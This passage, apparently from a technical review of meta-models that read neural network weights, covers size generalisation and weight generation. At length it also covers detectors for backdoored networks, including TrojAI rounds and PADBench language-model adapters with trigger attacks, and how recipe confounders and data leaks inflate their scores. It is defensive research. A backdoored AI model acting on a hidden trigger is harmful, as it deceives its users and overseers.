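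| Predict accuracy, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 8,000 each | 16 channels | 512 channels | 32 |

For the digit networks, this is an increase from about 700 weights to over a million. The team trained one set of base networks with μP and another with standard parameterization, using identical settings at the smallest width. The two sets therefore gave the meta-model equivalent training data and differed only in the wider test networks.

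On every task, the three changes improved on the ordinary graph metanetwork, and the matrix-product version scored higher still. All the meta-models did much better on wide networks when those networks were trained with μP. Only the matrix-product version combined with μP kept its scores nearly constant up to the largest widths. With standard parameterization, even that version's scores fell visibly as width grew.

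Part of that fall comes from the base networks. Without μP, the widest image-storing networks reproduced their images less well, even though Ma and colleagues had retuned the learning rate at every width. The decline was largest for networks that stored images of clothing. Ma and colleagues argue that this decline in quality is too small to explain the whole fall.

On the accuracy task, the choice of score matters because a metanetwork can rank networks well while predicting their accuracies badly. On CIFAR-10 networks with 512 channels, trained with μP, an unmodified version of ScaleGMN had a τ of 0.761 but an R² of −1.45, meaning its squared errors were about two and a half times those from always guessing the average. With the three changes, τ was 0.756 and R² rose to 0.714. The changes corrected the level of the predictions but barely affected the ranking, so someone who only wants to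 pick the best of several wide networks might not need them. On networks trained without μP, an ordinary graph metanetwork failed at both ranking and level, and the three changes alone did not fix this.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ma and colleagues also prove that this kind of transfer must work under certain conditions. Let Rₙ be a meta-model's expected error on base networks of width n. The size-generalisation gap is the largest difference between the error at the training width and the error at any greater width,

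sup over m ≥ n of |Rₙ − Rₘ|,

and two theorems state that it shrinks to zero as the training width n grows, if the base networks are fully connected and trained with μP.

The first theorem covers base networks with one hidden layer. It applies to any meta-model with the three changes, as long as the label varies smoothly with the function the base network computes. The second theorem covers base networks with any fixed number of layers, but it applies only to the matrix-product version of the meta-model. In its simplest form, it also assumes that such a meta-model could compute the label exactly, which is hard to verify for a label such as accuracy.

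The theorems guarantee equal error across widths but don't guarantee that the error is low, so a meta-model that predicts badly at the training width may predict just as badly at larger ones. They also describe a limit, and don't establish whether a width of 24 is large enough to be close to it. The good results at that width are experimental findings that the theorems help to explain.

A more practical limitation is that the theorems require the same training data, optimiser and distribution of training settings at every width. These settings include the number of training steps, but developers usually train larger networks for longer. The theorems also exclude two common practices, stopping a run when its validation score peaks and restarting a failed run. Some such condition is unavoidable, since narrow networks can't provide information about wide ones that train in an unrelated way.

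### New shapes of vision transformer

Real collections vary in more than width. The mixed transformer zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues varies the width, the depth (6 to 12 blocks), the number of attention heads and the relative size of the feed-forward layers. The team trained meta-models on 53 of these architectures, with at most 48.4 million weights, and tested them on six others. These are the results for predicting accuracy:

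| Meta-model | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.577 | 0.491 |
| Summary statistics | 0.795 | 0.554 |
| Row–column, three levels | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Row–column, two levels | 0.863 | 0.962 |

The best hierarchical model put about 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for summary statistics and 21% for the flat graph metanetwork, even though the flat model can take all these architectures as input.

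The six unseen architectures have between 2.4 and 33.5 million weights, which is within the size range of the training networks, so the test measures interpolation between sizes. All the networks in the zoo, including the test networks, also come from the same eight pre-trained parents, so the meta-models had already trained on related weights. In a separate experiment on transformers of one fixed size, the team withheld all the descendants of one parent from training, and every meta-model had a negative R² on them.

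Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tested the meta-models on nine larger architectures, with 60.3 to 85.9 million weights:

| Meta-model | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.079 | −2.444 |
| Summary statistics | 0.445 | −1.112 |
| Row–column, three levels | 0.207 | 0.046 |

No method was good at both ranking the networks and predicting their level of accuracy. Summary statistics ranked the networks best but exaggerated the differences between them. The hierarchical model predicted a realistic spread of accuracies, but its predictions were consistently too low.

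This failure contrasts sharply with the success of Ma and colleagues, because the largest test network was less than twice the size of the largest training network. The meta-models may have failed partly because the larger transformers were much more accurate, averaging 83% compared with 55% for the training networks. Nearly two-thirds of the larger transformers were more accurate than any network in the ordinary test sets, so the meta-models had to predict values that were almost absent from their training data. The transformers also differed in depth, and the team had fine-tuned them without any rule for adjusting training to width. Ma and colleagues tested their changes only on fully connected and convolutional networks, so it is unclear how much those changes would help here.

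### Converting weights between architectures

CrossGMN, the meta-model of Dayan and colleagues that supplies starting weights for distillation, must handle two architectures at once. It joins the large trained network and the small untrained one into one graph by adding edges between them. The neurons in each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the only way to connect two hidden layers without favouring an ordering is to join every neuron in one to every neuron in the other. Inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so CrossGMN joins each only to its counterpart. It then passes messages over the whole graph and outputs a correction to the small network's starting weights.

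Joining each layer of the deeper network to only one layer of the shallower one saves computation. Networks with ten and five hidden layers then need 10 joins instead of 50. In one test on digit networks, this worked as well as joining every pair of layers, with a median speed-up of 5.20 times compared with 5.13. With no joins between the two networks, the speed-up was 3.18 times.

To test transfer, Dayan and colleagues trained one CrossGMN on CIFAR-10 classifiers of four architectures, each converted to a small network with one hidden layer of eight neurons. They then applied it to two new source architectures. A speed-up below 1 means distillation was slower when it started from CrossGMN's output than when it started from the pruned network CrossGMN had been given.

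| Hidden layers of the large network | In training | Median speed-up | Faster | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 1.28 | 60% | 12% |
| 16, 16 | yes | 1.07 | 55% | 14% |
| 32 | yes | 1.40 | 65% | 6% |
| 32, 32 | yes | 1.54 | 66% | 10% |
| 64 | no | 1.38 | 61% | 11% |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | no | 0.87 | 41% | 17% |

CrossGMN worked as well on the wider network as on familiar ones, but it was usually counterproductive on the deeper one. With only one new architecture of each kind, this is weak evidence that depth is generally harder than width. The gains were modest even on familiar classifiers, so there was little benefit to transfer to new ones. The small network's architecture never changed, so the test covers new source architectures but not new target ones.

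### Generating weights for many sizes

*Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (Barot, Berenberg and Khajehabdollahi, July 2026) introduced MetaNCA, which turns a network's random starting weights into working ones. It is a borderline meta-model, because the weights it reads are not yet trained. A small learned rule updates each weight using that weight's current value, a short list of numbers stored with it, and the same information for the weights that share a neuron with it. After ten rounds of updates, the network is ready to use. The developer trains the rule by backpropagating the finished network's loss through all ten rounds.

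Because the rule uses only neighbouring weights, it can run on a network of any size within a family. Barot and colleagues trained one rule on three fully connected architectures for handwritten digits. It produced networks with at least 90% accuracy for most architectures with 30 or more neurons per layer, but some networks with layers of 10 neurons reached only 40% to 50%. Adding two training architectures raised the accuracy of those networks to at least 90%. One was the architecture that had given the worst result, and the other was among the largest in the test grid. As a result, many of the test networks now lay between training sizes rather than beyond them.

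Generalisation was more limited on a harder task. A rule trained on residual networks for CIFAR-100 with base widths of 16 and 20 channels produced networks with up to 29.9% accuracy, compared with about 42% from ordinary training. Accuracy dropped sharply at widths of 14 channels and below, even though 14 is only slightly narrower than the smallest training network. Barot and colleagues conclude that the rule had learned a strategy for a certain range of capacities, not a universal one. Very small networks are harder to train well by any method, which may account for part of the drop.

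### Depth, new families and the state of the evidence

Depth can also change without affecting the function. In the two-neuron network, a second hidden layer could pass on each neuron's output with a weight of 1, and the final output would be the same because ReLU doesn't change positive numbers. Ma and colleagues leave depth to future work because they don't know whether comparably simple changes could make a meta-model ignore such added layers. Their readout takes one mean per hidden layer, so in its basic form it doesn't accept a network with a different number of layers.

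There is even less evidence for transfer to a new family. Barot and colleagues trained a separate rule for each family, and Dayan and colleagues leave conversion between families to future work. The closest case is NiNo, the weight forecaster described earlier. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report that it was trained on networks no larger than a small GPT-2-style model and tested on a Llama-style one, but both are transformers.

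Of the four cases, only new widths have good evidence, which comes from small fully connected and convolutional networks trained under μP. For new members of a familiar family, the transformer test gave encouraging results within the range of training sizes but poor ones beyond it. The only result on depth alone is unfavourable, and none of these experiments tested a truly new family. A developer who needs predictions for larger or deeper networks should therefore include at least a few such networks in the training collection, or set aside some labelled ones to check the predictions.

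## When the meta-model learns how its training networks were made

A meta-model may score well without having learned anything about the property of interest. The training recipe shapes a network's weights, so if most backdoored networks in a zoo share one recipe and most clean ones share another, the meta-model can tell most of them apart by recognising the recipe.

Suppose a team trains 200 backdoored and 200 clean networks, each with either strong or weak weight decay. By accident, 180 of the backdoored networks get strong decay, but only 20 of the clean ones do. A classifier that sees only this setting, and calls every strong-decay network backdoored, would get these results:

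| Collection | Backdoored: strong, weak | Clean: strong, weak | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original zoo | 180, 20 | 20, 180 | 90% |
| Matched test | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 50% |
| Zoo with the opposite habit | 20, 180 | 180, 20 | 10% |

In the matched test, both settings are equally common in the two groups, and the classifier does no better than chance. Holding out a random quarter of the original zoo would not reveal the problem, because that quarter would have about the same proportions as the rest.

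A real meta-model reads all the weights and may use both the training recipe and traces of the backdoor itself, and its overall score does not show how much it relies on each. Scoring it only on the 200 strong-decay networks would remove the help it gets from weight decay, which is constant across them. But only 20 of those networks are clean, so the estimate would be rough.

Such an association can arise unintentionally. Implanting a backdoor may take extra training steps, or different people may train the backdoored and clean networks. The rules for selecting networks can also produce it. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round, a backdoored network qualified only if it scored above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions containing the trigger. A clean network has no trigger, so it could be rejected only for its score on ordinary questions. Recipes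 that make backdoors hard to learn could therefore become rarer in the backdoored group.

Accuracy can play the same role as weight decay in the example. Reese and colleagues call error rate and overall accuracy "significant confounders" in backdoor detection. Weight statistics predict accuracy so well that a meta-model might separate many backdoored networks from clean ones using even a modest gap in accuracy between the two groups.

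### Recipes are easy to read

Such an association is dangerous only if the meta-model can recover the training recipe from the weights. Eilertsen and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 image classifiers trained with randomly chosen recipes, after discarding those that had failed to learn. About 3,000 of the classifiers shared an architecture with 92,868 weights. On these, a deep meta-classifier identified five of six settings with fairly high accuracy, including the optimiser, the activation function and the initialisation method, but not the batch size.

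A much simpler linear classifier, which used 480 statistics of the layers such as means and percentiles, came close to the deep classifier's performance. It came closest when predicting the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. Models that use summary statistics can therefore readily pick up a training recipe, and a high score from one does not show that a zoo is free of artefacts.

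Traces of the training recipe are also spread widely across a network's weights. Eilertsen and colleagues trained other meta-classifiers on 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of a typical network, and these classifiers still worked well. The classifiers could also predict the size of the convolutional filters, to some extent, from the fully connected layers alone, so removing a suspicious layer from the input would probably not remove all the information about the recipe.

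The initialization method was among the easiest settings to infer from these small pieces. It also had the most influence on accuracy, on average, when the team fitted a linear formula to the recipes alone. Inferring the recipe is a somewhat legitimate way to predict accuracy, since a poor initialization method does make networks worse. But a predictor that relies on the initialization method will be of little use to a developer whose networks all start the same way. Relying on the recipe is harder to justify when detecting backdoors, because weight decay does not put a trigger into a network.

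### Leaks between training and test networks

A test can also be too easy because its networks are too closely related to the training networks. The clearest example is checkpoints from the same run, of which Eilertsen and colleagues saved 20 per run. If a researcher randomly put 80% of all checkpoints into the training set, then for a typical test checkpoint, there would be a 96% chance that the training set included the checkpoint saved just before or just after it. Copying the label of the nearest training network would then give an excellent score.

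A shared starting model is harder to judge. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI's early image classifiers started from different random weights, while later ones started from pre-trained networks and moved only slightly from them. They say this change made the problem simpler in some ways, especially for methods that analyse weights. Using a common starting model is legitimate if the detector will only read networks derived from it. But if the clean and backdoored networks have different starting models, the detector can tell them apart just by recognising the starting model. Balancing the starting models across the two classes removes that shortcut, but doesn't guarantee that a meta-model will work on networks derived from a new one. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues withheld all the networks derived from one vision transformer, every accuracy predictor had a negative R² on them.

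Too few recipes cause trouble even with a great many networks. Imagine a zoo with six recipes, three for backdoored networks and three for clean ones, in which a coin toss decided each of 20 two-way settings for each recipe. The chance that a particular setting divides the two groups perfectly is 2/2⁶, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Training a thousand networks from each recipe would not change this figure, because the zoo would still contain only six independent choices of each setting.

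### An unexplained signal in the size of weights

Most backdoor detectors in this literature learned from zoos that their developers or a competition's organisers built, and some of their results are hard to explain. For example, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weight tensors did not help identify backdoored ResNets, yet a random forest given each tensor's size separately was right 64% of the time.

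The numbers are consistent because averaging across layers can hide differences in individual layers. If clean networks had two layers of sizes 1 and 3, and backdoored networks had layers of sizes 3 and 1, every network would average 2, but either layer alone would separate the two groups perfectly. The cause of the difference is unclear, and Huster and colleagues concede that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

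Backdoor training might enlarge some layers and shrink others, but a difference in learning rate or number of steps could plausibly do the same. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Training a classifier on the recorded training recipes of the same networks would have been an informative comparison.

### When the triggers change

TrojAI's thirteenth round, the object detectors of February 2023, was a harder test because the training and test networks had different distributions and different triggers. Huster and colleagues' linear detector, which had an AUROC of at least 0.89 in the other rounds of their main comparison, fell to 0.52. Its cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when a detector assigns high probability to the wrong answer, was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

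The detector had evidently learned something that held for the training networks but not for the test ones. It could have been an accident of the zoo or a real trace that only the old triggers leave. The test backdoors were detectable, since a competing entry that searched for triggers reached 0.93. Dependence on the position of particular weights doesn't explain the failure, because versions of the detector that sort the weights scored between 0.53 and 0.56. The small number of training networks doesn't explain it either, because the question-answering round also had only about 40 per architecture, and the same method scored 0.97 there.

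Huster and colleagues also ran a more encouraging test on clothing classifiers they had trained themselves. Some had a checkerboard trigger, which changes the image little in total, and others had a faint watermark. The team fitted the detector to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks each time. The table shows AUROC.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Unsorted weights | Sorted weights |
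|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the detector does not depend on having seen the particular trigger. This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of round 13, but much weaker evidence against recipe reading, because both halves of the test came from one zoo, built by one team. If the backdoored networks had differed from the clean ones in some incidental way, the difference would probably have been present in both halves, and the detector would still have passed.

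### Overfitting among TrojAI's entries

Reese and colleagues describe a study of the detectors that teams submitted to three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021. The study covered every kind of detector, so its findings are not specific to methods that read weights.

The evaluators checked for overfitting by comparing each entry's performance on the public training networks with its performance on two withheld sets. One team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training networks and poorly on the withheld ones. Its next entry did worse on the training networks but better on both withheld sets, and met the programme's target for the round. This is direct evidence that the earlier detectors had fitted peculiarities of their training networks, but it doesn't show whether those peculiarities came from the recipe used to train the networks.

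The evaluators also ran each round's detectors on the other two rounds' networks. The same team's August 2020 detectors did poorly on the February 2021 networks, but some of its February 2021 detectors did well on the older networks. Another team's entries did well in December 2020 and poorly in the rounds before and after. The first team, at least, seems to have built more general detectors after seeing more kinds of network.

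Reese and colleagues later reran every entry from the 2023 question-answering round on leftover networks whose backdoors mostly failed. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. Detectors that respond to a working backdoor would probably have done worse than that, while detectors that respond to side effects of the training procedure would not. But a half-learned trigger also changes the weights, so the result doesn't settle which kind these were. In a language-model round, four detectors with perfect scores on the official test networks did worse on networks with weaker backdoors, and one fell to roughly chance.

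### Adapters with unfamiliar attacks

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of transfer and uses PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. Its detector describes the change to each attention head with 16 numbers based on singular values and passes them to a logistic regression. It reached an AUROC of 0.9986 on new adapters of the kinds used in training. The team then withheld one kind at a time from training. The first four rows of the table are attacks on adapters that classify news articles.

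| Kind of adapter | Present in training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence as trigger | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| RIPPLE attack, with rare words | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| Sentence structure as trigger | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Writing style as trigger | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Alpaca attack on instruction-following | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 1.000 | 0.263 |

A near-perfect score on familiar kinds therefore did not reliably predict the score on a new one. The detector still handled most unfamiliar ranks well. When the team trained it on a single attack and withheld one rank at a time, AUROC never fell below 0.96. With a wider mixture of attacks, withholding rank 256 gave 0.887. The detector also scored above 0.99 on four other adapter methods when the team withheld each of them.

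The AdaLoRA result resembles the bottom row of the weight-decay example. The AUROC of 0.263 is far below chance, so the detector mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute this to the way AdaLoRA distributes rank among the matrices during training. The adapter method is part of the recipe, so a change of recipe reversed the relation between the features and the label. This shows that the detector's rule is not general. But a backdoor may really affect AdaLoRA adapters differently, in which case the rule correctly described the other methods and was not an accident of the collection.

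Adding variety to the training set did not reliably help. On triggers based on sentence structure, a detector trained only on the writing-style attack scored 0.996, one trained on all three of the other news attacks scored 0.910, and one trained on a still wider mixture scored 0.878. But a defender could not have known in advance that the writing-style attack was the best one to train on.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had classified every test adapter correctly when training and test adapters shared the same two triggers. On unseen news attacks, its AUROC averaged 0.48. The unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain this low score, because the detector scored only 0.41 and 0.45 on two of the attacks it had trained on. This version used five numbers instead of the original 20, and PADBench lacks two of the four attention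 matrices that the original method uses. The comparison shows that the method does not carry over easily to another group's adapters, but it does not identify the reason.

### What would prove an artefact

A lower score on new attacks does not by itself prove that a meta-model has learned how its training networks were made, because new attacks can leave different traces. The hand-designed statistic that Kabra and colleagues used for comparison also failed on a weaker backdoor, even though it involves no learned meta-model.

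Proving that a model relies on a suspected cue requires changing the cue while keeping the label fixed, or removing the real signal and finding that the score does not fall. Reese and colleagues give a clear example with probes that had to recognise from a language model's activations that a backdoor was taking effect. Even probes on the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing, performed quite well. But when the clean examples also contained a decoy trigger, these probes did no better than guessing, which showed that they had only been detecting the trigger's presence. The evidence is nearly as clear for the 45% plateau in Kabra and colleagues' simulation task, where a control without the relevant weights reached the same score.

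None of the studies that detect backdoors from weights intervened on the training recipe in this way. The overfitting study shows that some detectors fitted their training networks too closely, and the AdaLoRA result shows that a rule can reverse under a new training method. The signal in weight sizes, the collapse in round 13 and the detection of failed backdoors are all consistent with detectors recognizing the training recipe, but also with other explanations.

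There is also good evidence that some detectors pick up more than differences in the training recipe. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested small image classifiers, pairing each backdoored network with a clean twin that had the same recipe and seed. Even summary statistics separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the backdoors did leave a detectable trace in these networks.

### Generators that copy their training networks

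Meta-models that generate weights have a similar problem. Their developers usually test whether the generated networks are accurate, and a copy of an accurate training network passes that test. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four generators and found that almost all of their outputs were near-copies or simple blends of training networks.

For three of the generators, the team measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest training network, and compared it with the distance from each training network to its nearest neighbour. If a generator had trained on copies with reordered neurons, they accounted for the reordering.

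| Generator | Networks it generates | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | house-number classifiers | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | digit classifiers | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | networks that store 3D shapes | 109.5 | 7.0 |

Networks with similar weights can behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared the classifiers' errors and the stored shapes, which were very similar too. As a baseline, they added random noise to training networks until the noisy copies were about as novel as the generated networks. The noisy copies often performed as well or better. For Hyper-Representations, the comparison used training networks that had passed through the generator's own autoencoder, which had already made them less accurate.

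The fourth generator, p-diff, did beat the noise baseline, and its networks were slightly more accurate than the ones it was trained on. But its training set was 300 checkpoints saved at consecutive steps of a single run, which left it little to learn beyond their average. Its output clustered around that average, and averaging 16 of the checkpoints gave networks with similar accuracy and novelty.

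Changing the size of the generators, training them for less time or adding regularisation did not solve the problem. Adding reordered copies to HyperDiffusion's training set, even with only one extra ordering, stopped it from producing meaningful shapes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that architectures with built-in symmetry might do better.

Generated weights that resemble an existing network can still be useful as a starting point for further training, as long as they save more time than starting from that network would. The study did not include SANE or its successors trained on public repositories, so it doesn't show how much those systems copy. Comparing them with the noise and averaging baselines would test this with little compute.

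### A testing procedure

The checks below start with those that need no new networks. Each rules out a different shortcut, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

1. Train a model on the recipe alone. Give it every recorded setting, the number of training steps and each network's measured accuracy, but no weights. For a backdoor detector, the result should be close to guessing. If this model reaches 0.90 and the meta-model 0.92, the weights have contributed very little. Unterthiner and colleagues included such a baseline for accuracy prediction. The check can't cover settings that nobody recorded.

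2. Compare the meta-model with summary statistics. If they perform equally well, there is no reason to credit the larger model with understanding how the weights connect. An even cruder baseline is the total size of the weights, which Kabra and colleagues used. It scored 0.41 on their standard backdoor, so simply looking for larger weights would not have worked there.

3. Split the zoo by group instead of by network, and repeat the test for each kind of group:

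| Withhold together | Shortcut this blocks |
|---|---|
| All checkpoints of a run | Matching near-copies |
| All runs with a recipe | Memorising a recipe's label |
| All descendants of a parent | Recognising the family |
| All networks with an attack | Recognising a known trigger or its effect |

Splitting by recipe may not reveal that a classifier relies on how the networks were trained. In the weight-decay example, strong decay could still be correlated with backdoors among the withheld recipes, and the classifier would keep its high score.

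4. Train matched pairs to break that association. Each backdoored network gets a clean twin with the same recipe, starting weights and order of examples. Both twins belong on the same side of the split, and if one fails the quality check, the other has to go too. The test is how often the backdoored twin gets the higher score. With 20 pairs, a detector that guesses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A third network, trained on images that contain the trigger but have correct labels, would show whether the detector responds to the backdoor or merely to unusual training images.

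5. Test on withheld networks that someone else made. TrojAI did part of this by running finished detectors on unreleased networks, so nobody could inspect those networks and adjust a detector by hand. But the organisers had made both the training and the test networks, and Pitzalis and colleagues likewise took both from PADBench. A separate builder, with different code and habits, is more likely to break associations that the original builder never noticed.

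The developer should also fix the detector's threshold before this last test. Pitzalis and colleagues set theirs using the known number of backdoored test adapters, and they caution that the resulting accuracy figures do not show how well the detector would perform in use. The outside collection does not need to be large. With 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks, the AUROC from random guessing has a standard error of about 0.08, so a fall from 0.95 to chance would be easy to see.
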